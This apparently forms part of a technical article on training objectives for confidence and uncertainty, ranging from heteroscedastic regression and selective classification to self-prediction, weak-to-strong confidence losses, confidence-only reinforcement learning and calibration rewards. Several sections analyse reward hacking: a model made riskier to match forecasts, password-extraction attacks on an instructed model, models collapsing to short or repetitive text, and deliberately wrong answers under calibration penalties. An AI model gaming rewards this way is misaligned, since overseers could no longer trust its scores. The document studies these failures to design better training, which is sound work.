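$$L_\beta = \lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ mark a stop-gradient. The slope on the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary NLL and $\beta=1$ gives every example equal weight. At $\beta=0.5$, the slopes of the two points with error 1 are 1 and 0.2. The stop-gradient is necessary because training could otherwise lower the loss just by shrinking the multiplier.

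Both $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=1$ fitted the sine wave. In the simulation with the moving object, the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) was 0.0192 with the NLL, 0.0064 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.0068 with squared error. Squared error gave the most accurate means, or tied for the most accurate, on all 12 standard tabular datasets. The NLL did so on five, $\beta=0.5$ on seven and $\beta=1$ on nine. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point because it also gave good likelihoods, which depend on the variance as well as the mean.

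It may seem odd that $\beta=1$ didn't match squared error on all 12 datasets, since the slope on the mean is the same. But the variance loss can still change the shared layers. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, block both effects. They train the mean on squared error and put a stop-gradient between the shared layers and the variance head:

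$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 - \log \mathcal{N}\bigl(y;\, \lfloor\mu\rfloor,\, \sigma^2(\lfloor z\rfloor)\bigr).$$

Here $z$ is the output of the shared layers and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density. They call a model faithful if adding the variance output doesn't make its predicted means less accurate. Their version is faithful by construction, because the mean trains exactly as it would without the variance output.

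They tested this on 11 tabular datasets, three of which appear below. The figures are root mean squared errors on held-out data, in units of the target's standard deviation.

| Training method | Naval | Yacht | Superconductivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only, squared error | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.326 |
| NLL | 0.533 | 0.657 | 0.388 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.327 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.327 |
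| Equal weights, no stop-gradient | 0.207 | 0.135 | 0.370 |
| Stop-gradient, NLL weights | 0.581 | 0.454 | 0.358 |
| Both changes | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.326 |

On the naval and yacht data, the NLL made the error more than 20 times as large. The stop-gradient alone hardly helped on the naval data, so the damage there can't have come only through the shared layers. Equal weights alone helped more but still left the error eight times too large. That version also did much worse than β-NLL with $\beta=1$, although the slope on the mean is the same in both. This is probably because β-NLL also scales down the slope on the variance, which otherwise becomes very large when the variance is small and disturbs the shared layers.

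Neither repair prevents the predicted variance from collapsing. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes how this happens when a network is large enough to fit every training point exactly, including the noise. As the errors go to zero, the variance follows at an accelerating rate. The network then appears certain about every prediction, including wrong ones on new inputs. The paper proposes fitting the variance after the mean, on held-out data. Like other post-hoc training, this also removes the weighting problem. Joint training remains in use, and *CAAL* (2026), a method for choosing which atmospheric data to label, uses both β-NLL and the faithful loss as baselines.

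### When a low weight is the right one

Lowering the weight of uncertain examples is correct when their labels are noisy. Suppose someone measures the same quantity twice, with an error variance of 1 the first time and 25 the second. The plain average has an error variance of $(1+25)/4=6.5$, which is worse than using the first measurement alone. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance reduces the error variance to 0.96, slightly better than the first measurement alone. The NLL applies the same weights when the predicted variances are right.

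*Heteroscedasticity of Denoising Score Matching with Generalised Smooth Noise* (2025) argues for such weights in training diffusion models, because fitting all regions equally when some are noisier than others can slow training and encourage overfitting. But the paper also shows that the statistically best weights can make the gradients more variable, and that an approximation to those weights can be easier to train with.

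A learned variance can't distinguish a noisy label from a poor fit, because either can cause a large error. Early in training, when the model is still learning its features, most errors come from a poor fit. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that no single loss is right for every task, and that the modeller should choose how much weight to give uncertain points.

Some of Stirn and colleagues' own results support partial down-weighting. They trained networks to predict how well guide sequences direct Cas13, a protein that destroys chosen RNA molecules. Biologists had measured each guide several times, so the networks could learn from either the individual measurements or their averages, which are less noisy. The errors on one of the three datasets were as follows.

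| Training data | Squared error | NLL | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw repeats | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.286 | 0.294 |
| Averages | 0.279 | 0.285 | 0.272 | 0.274 |

On the raw repeats, $\beta=0.5$ beat squared error and $\beta=1$ did not, which suggests that the lower weight on noisy points caused the gain. On the averages, $\beta=1$ gave most of the gain, so it may have come from the variance gradient in the shared layers. The full NLL weights didn't help in either case. These differences are small, but $\beta=0.5$ was the most accurate method, or tied for most accurate, on both versions of all three datasets. The faithful loss can't produce such gains, because its means are identical to those of a network without a variance head.

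Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further than equal weights and raise the weight of uncertain examples. They work with data in which some labels are rare, such as a collection of faces with few old people. They illustrate the problem with a clear photograph of an 80-year-old, for which the model's range might be 70 to 90, while for a clear photograph of a 35-year-old it might be 33 to 37. The NLL would then give the rare face much less weight than the common one. Their loss for the mean is

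$$\bigl(1 + w(y)\,\lfloor\sigma\rfloor\bigr)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2,$$

where $w(y)$ is larger for rarer labels. With $w=1$, the two points with error 1 and variances 1 and 25 have slopes of 2 and 6, so the uncertain point now counts three times as much as the other.

On two datasets of faces and one of virus proteins, Zhou and colleagues report the best results for rare labels on two measures of error and competitive results on a third. Their method also includes a loss that rearranges the features, which may account for part of the improvement. The weights could also hurt training by emphasizing poor-quality examples. In another of their illustrations, a blurred photograph of a 35-year-old has a range of 30 to 40. The variance is higher because the picture is poor, and extra weight can't recover details lost to the blur. The small $w(y)$ for common ages limits this problem, but a blurred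 picture of an 80-year-old would get a very high weight.

### SelectiveNet

Image classifiers can also learn weights from a decision to abstain. *SelectiveNet* trains its selection head together with the classifier for a chosen coverage, the share of inputs that the system should answer. If $\ell_i$ is the classifier's loss on picture $i$ and $g_i$, between 0 and 1, is the selection head's output, the selective part of the loss is

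$$r + 32\,\max(0,\; c-\bar g)^2, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i},$$

where $c$ is now the target coverage and $\bar g$ is the average of the $g_i$. As *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) points out, the network doesn't actually reject anything during training. It gives every example a soft weight, and $g_i$ is that weight.

Suppose four pictures have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. If all four have $g=1$, then $r=0.6$. If the last has $g=0$, $r$ falls to 0.13 and coverage is 75%. With a target of 75%, there is no penalty, so rejecting the last picture lowers the total loss. With a target of 90%, the penalty is $32\times0.15^2=0.72$, which brings the total to 0.85, higher than the 0.6 from keeping the picture. The slope of $r$ with respect to $g_i$ is $(\ell_i-r)/\sum_j g_j$. Training therefore lowers the weight of pictures whose loss is above the current weighted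 average, until the increase in the coverage penalty outweighs the decrease in $r$.

This weighting could fix the choice of pictures too early, much as training with the NLL can settle on a poor fit. Before the network has useful features, it would concentrate on whichever pictures happened to have low losses. The auxiliary head guards against this by learning the same classification task with equal weight on every picture. Its loss makes up half the total, so rejected pictures continue to train the shared layers. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), a follow-up, also describes the auxiliary head as protection against overfitting to the pictures the network is confident about.

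*SelectiveNet* plots the features of a network trained for 70% coverage and shows that rejected pictures of different classes are mixed together, while an ordinary network separates them fairly well. The paper suggests that the network saves its capacity for pictures it will have to answer. The resulting increase in error at nearby coverages was modest. At 90% coverage, the same network had an error of 2.65% on the pictures it answered, compared with 2.43% for a network trained for 90% and 2.89% for an ordinary classifier that rejected pictures by their top probability.

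*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) compares these results on CIFAR-10 with those of two later methods, both of which add a class for abstention. Deep Gamblers trains this class with a loss modelled on betting, and self-adaptive training also mixes a running average of the model's earlier predictions into the loss. The table gives the error on the pictures each system answers.

| Coverage | Ordinary classifier, top probability | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
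|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

At 100% coverage no system abstains, so that row compares only how well the systems classify. Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training are about 0.7 points ahead there, which suggests that much of their advantage at lower coverages comes from better classification rather than better choices about what to reject. SelectiveNet can't be judged from this row because it was trained only for coverages up to 95%, and its entry seems to repeat the ordinary classifier's.

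Feng and co-authors later tested the selection mechanisms by keeping the trained networks but ranking the pictures by the classifier's own scores, ignoring the selection head or the abstention class. This gave lower errors at every coverage on every dataset they tried. They concluded that SelectiveNet and similar methods had done well because their training produced a better classifier, and that the learned selection was worse than the ordinary confidence score.

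In one set of results from a broader comparison, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), neither SelectiveNet's selection head nor its classifier was clearly better than an ordinary classifier. At 90% coverage, SelectiveNet's error was 11.4% with its selection head and 10.4% with its classifier's top probability, while the ordinary classifier's error was 10.3%. At 85% coverage, the errors were 8.1%, 8.5% and 9.2%, respectively. The margins of error are about 1.4 points either way, so none of these differences is reliable.

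If the classifier improves, the cause could be the lower weight on hard pictures or the auxiliary head, which gives the shared layers a second version of the task. Training the same network with every $g_i$ fixed at 1 would separate these two explanations, because it would remove the weighting but keep both classification heads.

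## When the predictor changes to match the estimate

A confidence objective can change the predictor even if every example keeps the same weight, because training can move the target towards the estimate instead of improving the estimate. The predictor may still change when the target is detached.

### One activation as both input and target

An activation is one of the numbers that a layer computes. Suppose an activation $a$ is 4 and a head guesses its value as $0.5a$, which is 2. The squared error is

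$$(0.5a - a)^2 = (2-4)^2 = 4.$$

The activation is both the head's input and the target, so its slope has two parts. The part through the input is $2(2-4)\times 0.5=-2$, because a larger input would raise the guess toward the target. The part through the target is $-2(2-4)=+4$, because a larger target would be farther from the guess. A stop-gradient can remove either part or both.

| Stop-gradient on | Slope for $a$ | Effect of a training step |
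|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2 | $a$ shrinks |
| The target | −2 | $a$ grows |
| The input | +4 | $a$ shrinks faster |
| Both | 0 | $a$ stays the same |

With no stop-gradient, a step of size 0.1 lowers $a$ to 3.8 and the error to 3.61. With the target detached, the same step raises $a$ to 4.2. This moves the guess up to 2.1, closer to the old target of 4, but it also moves the target up to 4.2, so the error grows to 4.41. Only stop-gradients on both the target and the input to the guess leave $a$ unchanged, and Kirchhof and colleagues ended up using both.

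The head can learn too. If its estimate is $wa$, the slope for $w$ is −16 in all four cases, much steeper than any slope for $a$. If $w$ and $a$ train together in very small steps at the same learning rate, $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1, where the estimate is exact. Meanwhile $a$ barely changes, ending at about 3.97 with nothing detached and 4.09 with only the target detached. But if $w$ were stuck at 0.5, $a$ would shrink to 0 in the first case and grow without limit in the second. The predictor therefore changes most when the head learns slowly or can't represent the correct estimate.

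*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* studies a full-scale version of this problem, in which a network learns by predicting its own future internal representations. A network that always produces the same representation has no prediction error, but the representation is useless. The paper finds that detaching the target and training the prediction head faster than the rest of the network are both crucial for avoiding this. For a confidence head that predicts squared loss, the equivalent would be the earlier example of a model that assigns 0.5 to everyone, whose loss is perfectly predictable. In joint training, the main loss normally counteracts this. Training a language model to give descriptions consistent with its own answers raises a similar issue, because the answers can change to fit the descriptions.

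### Networks that predict their own activations

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, left the target attached to find out whether networks would make themselves easier to predict. They gave ordinary classifiers extra outputs that predicted the activations of some of their own inner layers. If $a$ stands for the $n$ activations and $\hat a$ for the predictions, the loss was

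$$\mathcal{L} = w_c\,L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\,\|\hat a - a\|^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss. The extra outputs don't estimate whether a label is right, so they are not a confidence score. But their target depends on the network's parameters, just as an attached confidence target does.

The researchers expected the networks to become simpler, and measured simplicity in two ways. One was the spread of the weights in the last layer, since a narrow spread means many weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses. They removed the extra outputs before measuring so that the networks they compared had the same structure. They trained each version ten times.

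| Task | Network | Weight on self-prediction | Accuracy compared with no self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64 to 512 units | 1 to 50 | Little change in most versions, but very low in the smallest networks at high weights |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | ResNet-18 with an added layer of 2,000 units | 0.5 to 2 | No improvement |
| IMDB (film reviews) | Text classifier with a hidden layer of 128 units | 100 and 500 | Slight improvement |

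Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks, apart from the digit networks that failed to learn. The RLCT generally fell further as the weight on self-prediction rose, but the spread of the network's weights on CIFAR-10 didn't do so consistently. The RLCT is hard to estimate, and the researchers chose the settings for it partly by judging the shape of training curves, so the agreement between the two measures is more convincing than either one alone.

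Self-prediction can harm accuracy. Networks with 64 or 128 hidden units no longer learned to recognise digits properly when the weight was 20 or 50, although the task is easy and the ordinary networks were close to 100% accurate. A later comment in the forum discussion of the paper suggests that self-prediction does little harm when a network has spare capacity, and that the highest safe weight would fall as the task became harder. These experiments don't test that suggestion directly, but the failure of the smallest networks is consistent with it.

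### Self-prediction or smaller activations?

Another commenter on the researchers' forum post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose the network always predicts zero for its activations. The prediction loss is then proportional to $\|a\|^2$, and training reduces it by making the activations small. This is activation regularisation, a penalty on the size of the activations, and it requires no information about the network's own state. Predicting any other fixed values would have a similar effect, but the activations would move towards those values instead of zero.

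The researchers agreed that the two losses resemble each other. If the head's guess is $Wa$, where $W$ is a weight matrix, the loss is $\|Ea\|^2$, where $E=W-I$ is zero when the head copies its input exactly. But they replied that the gradient with respect to $W$ is $2Eaa^\top$, which depends on how the activations vary together, so the network has to learn to predict a changing pattern and not just shrink it. They also reported that $E$ did not go to zero during training.

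But the objection is about how the activations change, which this slope doesn't describe because it is for the head. The slope of the loss with respect to the activations is $2E^\top E a$, and a small step against it shortens the vector $a$ whenever $Ea$ is not zero. In the example with one activation, $E=-0.5$ and the slope is $2\times0.25\times4=2$, as before. If $E$ stays away from zero, the loss keeps pushing the activations to be smaller, which supports the objection. Unlike a plain penalty, though, the push is strongest on the combinations of activations that the head predicts worst.

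One could test how much this difference matters by training the same networks with a penalty on $\|a\|^2$ in place of the prediction loss, adjusting its weight until the activations had the same average size, and comparing the spread of the weights and the RLCT. If the networks became equally simple, self-prediction would add nothing to the effect. A version with a detached target would show how far the result depends on the network changing its activations directly. The researchers said they would run the comparison with activation regularisation and report back, but neither the discussion nor the later summary page by Premakumar and colleagues gives a result.

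The paper also doesn't report how accurately the networks predicted their activations. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether they became easier to predict or just simpler. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) builds on the idea, but its networks predict how altering part of their internal structure will affect their function, so predicting their current activations is not enough.

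### Training a model so that its failures are easy to forecast

Sometimes the objective is meant to change the predictor. A developer may test a language model on a million prompts before release, but users will later send it billions. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to use the smaller set to forecast the worst failures. Each prompt gets a risk score, such as one based on the probability of a harmful reply, and the forecast extends the pattern of the highest scores to rarer prompts.

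Suppose one test prompt in 10 scores above 1, one in 100 above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3. Each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 1, so the forecast is that one prompt in a million will score above 6. In general, if $S(\tau)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\tau$, the method fits the line

$$\log S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

to the highest test scores and extends it. The forecast fails if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100,000 belongs to such a kind and scores 9, a million prompts will contain about ten of them, and the forecast of 6 will be far too low. No forecaster can avoid this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

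Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, therefore change the model instead of the forecaster. At each training step they split a large set of tasks at random into a small fit set, which stands in for the test, and a large deployment set. Their forecastability loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}} = \sum_j w_j\,\bigl(\hat Q_j - Y_j\bigr)^2,$$

where $Y_j$ is the $j$-th highest score in the deployment set, $\hat Q_j$ is the forecast of it from the fit set, and $w_j$ is a weight. The sum covers the scores that lie beyond the range of the fit set. Gradients pass through both the forecast and the actual scores. Because the forecaster is a fixed procedure with no trained parameters, changing the model is the only way to reduce the loss.

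When a forecast is too low, the model can make it accurate by becoming riskier on the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum did a run with no protection against this and the same split throughout. The squared forecast error on new tasks fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main remedy is a mask that passes each score's gradient only when following it would lower that score. All the scores depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers one can still raise another. For this reason, they also measured the risk after training.

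Their language-model experiment was a password game. They instructed Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, never to reveal a password in its instructions, then sent it prompts designed to extract the password. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A fit set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

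The other experiment used a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between squares to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The risk score was the agent's regret, the amount by which its expected reward fell short of the best possible. For comparison, Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to minimise the risk directly, without considering the forecast. In the table, a factor of 10 means that training divided the original error or regret by 10.

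| Result on new tasks, unless stated | Forecastability loss | Direct risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Password game, reduction in squared forecast error | About 60 times | Under 6 times |
| Gridworld, reduction in squared forecast error | 14 times | 15 times |
| Gridworld, same after a fitted correction to the forecast | 52 times | 26 times |
| Gridworld, reduction in worst regret | 3.5 times | 2.6 times |
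| Gridworld, gain in average reward on the original training tasks | 27% | 18% |

In the password game, both methods lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so lower risk alone can't explain the better forecasts. The gridworld results are less clear, because training the agent to play better improved the forecast as much as the forecastability loss did, and the loss had an advantage only after the correction.

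Neither experiment showed much harm to the main task. The gridworld agent collected more reward than before. On ordinary prompts, forecastability training changed the language model's first generated token over a hundred times less than direct risk minimisation did, measured by KL divergence. This figure overstates the advantage, because that token came at the start of the model's hidden reasoning. At the first token of a reply, the difference was only about twofold.

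Training on real prompts initially did more damage to the model's replies. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, and scored the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The original forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In the first training runs, the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied at the start of the hidden reasoning, and the model's replies collapsed under both training methods. Schwarzer and Niekum then moved the penalty to the first token of the reply and replaced the mask with constraints that keep the scores close to their original values. After these changes, the model answered normally and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 3.2. Both this gain and the change to the model were much smaller than in the password game.

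A model could also lower its risk scores without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first token of a reply, so the model might have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained model leaked it in none. Any use of the method should include checks like this, because an easily forecast score is useful only if it still measures the failure people care about.

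### Reinforcing a strong model's own answers

Some objectives use the model's own answer as the target. They raise the model's confidence whether or not the answer is right, but they can still improve accuracy if its confident answers are better than its other source of guidance.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used such an objective in work at OpenAI that first appeared in 2023. They trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A strong model trained this way may copy its supervisor's mistakes even when it could have given a better answer. Their auxiliary confidence loss counters this by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. As given in the first version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the loss for a yes-or-no question is

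$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f_t).$$

Here $f$ is the strong model's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the weak model's, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, extended to allow probabilities as targets. The target $\hat f_t$ is 1 if $f$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Training with this loss has the same effect as training on a single mixed label, $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f_t$.

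Suppose the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the strong model gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold. Ordinary training would pull the strong model towards 0.3 and change its answer to "no". With $\alpha=0.5$, the mixed label is 0.65, so the strong model becomes less confident but keeps its answer. With $\alpha=0.75$, the label is 0.825, so training makes the strong model slightly more confident in "yes", even though the weak model favours "no".

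Burns and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. They raised it gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had more influence at the start. They chose the threshold so that exactly half of each batch fell above it. This matches their balanced datasets and prevents the loss from favouring a model that answers "yes" to everything. The threshold would need adjustment for questions where one answer is more common.

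They measured the results by the performance gap recovered, which is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. Across 22 language datasets, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery from about 25% of the gap to nearly 80%. It also made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's errors.

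The benefit depended on the student being much more capable than the supervisor. For smaller students, the loss performed slightly worse than ordinary training. It also sometimes hurt performance where the supervisor was nearly as good as the student, or where larger models did worse even with correct labels. This makes sense, because reinforcing the student's answer helps only if the student is more likely than the supervisor to be right when the two disagree.

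*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the loss on models from the GPT-2 series, using data about harmless replies, and found only a slight improvement. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 because they expected a larger value to make training unstable with their small batches. The models were also much smaller than GPT-4, so the result is compatible with the earlier finding that the gain depends on model size.

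*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found a different drawback. The paper tried to use a weak model to teach a strong one a style of answering without making the strong model less accurate. It couldn't change the strong model's training loss, so it imitated the confidence loss by training the strong model on two answers to each question, one from the weak model and one of its own. Accuracy improved, but the strong model learned less of the style, because its own answers preserved its existing behaviour, including the part that the training was supposed to change.

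*Vision Superalignment* (2024) tries to apply the loss more selectively in image models by weighting each example according to the model's confidence. This should help where the model is more accurate when it is more confident. When the model is confidently wrong, though, the weighting would presumably reduce the influence of the correct label where it is most needed.

### Confidence as the only reward

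The auxiliary confidence loss still includes labels from a supervisor. In 2025, researchers began to train language models on reasoning problems with no labels at all, using the model's own confidence as the only reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, so a model gains when it concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens. If $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, the reward is

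$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t.$$

Accuracy rose along with confidence during training. The researchers compared the confidence-based reward with two other rewards based on the model's own outputs, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of mathematics and science questions. They also tried random rewards, which worked clearly less well. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, and the model's confidence must have contained useful information about its answers.

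He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both why such training works and why it may later fail. They focus on majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. Training also includes a KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, on departures from the current model. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best policy for this reward gives it the probability

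$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and $p=0.4$, the new probability is 0.64. Repeating the calculation gives 0.83 and then 0.93. Actual training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 1 if every update raises it and the majority answer stays the same. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the process strengthens the majority answer whether or not it is right.

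This process, called sharpening, can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. On a second question, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Complete sharpening raises accuracy on the first question to 100% and lowers it on the second to 0%. Average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%, although the model has learned nothing new about either question.

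He and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, training it on a large set of mathematics problems and testing it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, majority voting matched or exceeded training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five rewards and varied several training settings, including the size of the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly every version eventually got worse, and the most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

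The way a model failed depended on how the reward measured confidence.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
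| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The answers are short because each added token lowers the probability of the whole answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. A model can therefore get a much higher reward by leaving out its reasoning. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but the model can then raise its average by repeating text that is easy to predict. The proof about sharpening doesn't cover these failures, which depend on the form of the reward as well as on what the model knew at the start.

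He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. They checked its greedy answer, which it forms by always choosing the most probable next token. After training, this answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its greedy answer, but whether that answer was right did not change.

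In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems for which the most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. They suggest that sharpening carries over between problems and helps wherever the model's confidence matches correctness. They also found that training on small, specialised datasets could avoid collapse, so brief training of this kind may be useful even if long training is not.

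*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) cites several other studies that found early gains followed by a decline. To address this, its method compares the self-certainty of different answers and uses the resulting signal selectively. The paper reports better results than earlier methods that rely on internal feedback. Selective use may filter out some misleading rewards, but a wrong answer that looks confident by every internal measure could still be rewarded.

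He and colleagues consider external checks more promising for long training runs. A program can test whether a proposed solution to an arithmetic puzzle reaches the required number, however confident the model is. In their initial experiments, a model trained to verify its own solutions to such problems kept improving without the same collapse. Rewards for calibrated confidence also need information about which answers are right, since otherwise a model could earn them by becoming certain of everything.

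## Rewarding the answer and the stated confidence together

If a program can mark answers right or wrong, developers can reward a language model for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. The model writes a number such as 0.7 after its answer, and the reward depends partly on how well that number matches the mark. But reinforcement learning acts on everything the model writes, so rewarding the number can also change the answer. The model can increase its reward by estimating its chance of being right more accurately, or by giving answers for which that chance is easier to estimate. The easiest are answers that are certain to be wrong, which the model can write for any question.

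### The largest safe weight

Suppose the chosen answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $q$. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero if the model states $q=p$. The second term depends only on which answer the model chose. If its best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and it states 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "banana", and states 0, the penalty is 0. A model trained on this penalty alone therefore does best by answering "banana", unless it has an answer certain to be right.

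Adding a reward of 1 for each right answer fixes this. The expected total is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected total. If the penalty has a weight $w$, the expected total is $p-w\,p(1-p)$.

| Chance of being right | Correctness reward only | Brier penalty, w = 1 | Brier penalty, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
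| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $w=3$, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any answer with $p$ below 2/3, and an answer with a 0.1 chance of being right scores higher than one with a 0.3 chance. The slope of the total with respect to $p$ is $1-w+2wp$. This slope is smallest at $p=0$, where it equals $1-w$, so the total rises over the whole range only if $w$ is at most 1. With a larger weight, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than every answer with $p$ below $1-1/w$.

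Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove a condition that covers other scoring rules too. Let $S(q,1)$ be the penalty for stating $q$ and being right, and $S(q,0)$ the penalty for stating $q$ and being wrong. If a right answer earns $\lambda$, better answers never earn less exactly when

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at any stated confidence. For the Brier penalty, the hardest case is a right answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 1 for being right but loses $w$ to the penalty.

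The logarithmic score fails this test at every positive weight. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so with a correctness reward of 1 the condition becomes

$$w\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p} \le 1.$$

The left side grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so a smaller weight restricts the problem to less likely answers but does not remove it. At $w=1$, the expected reward falls as $p$ rises from 0 to about 0.27, and at $w=0.1$ it falls only until $p$ reaches about 0.00005.

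Even a safe weight can weaken the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to a plain correctness reward but only 0.0075 to the combined reward with $w=1$. For a single answer, the combined reward is $2q-q^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong, a difference of $2q$. A model that states a confidence of 0.9 gains 1.8 by being right, while one that states 0.1 gains only 0.2. Low confidence therefore reduces the training signal for the answer, much as a high predicted variance does in regression. Lowering $w$ reduces this effect, and honest confidence remains optimal at any positive weight. However, errors in the stated confidence are then penalized less, so training may correct them more slowly.

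### Experts who can change the outcome

Paying people for forecasts creates the same problem. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company that runs a prediction market on whether its product will be released successfully. An employee who can sabotage the product can guarantee its failure and be paid for predicting it. Under the Brier penalty, sabotage would improve the employee's expected score whenever the outcome was otherwise uncertain.

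Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it never rewards the expert for acting against the interests of the person paying, and they work out which proper scoring rules have this property. The correctness reward in language-model training serves the same purpose by making success worth more to the model. When the experts are $n$ people, an aligned scheme may in the worst case cost on the order of $n$ times as much as one designed without this requirement. The added expense matters less in training, where the reward is only a number.

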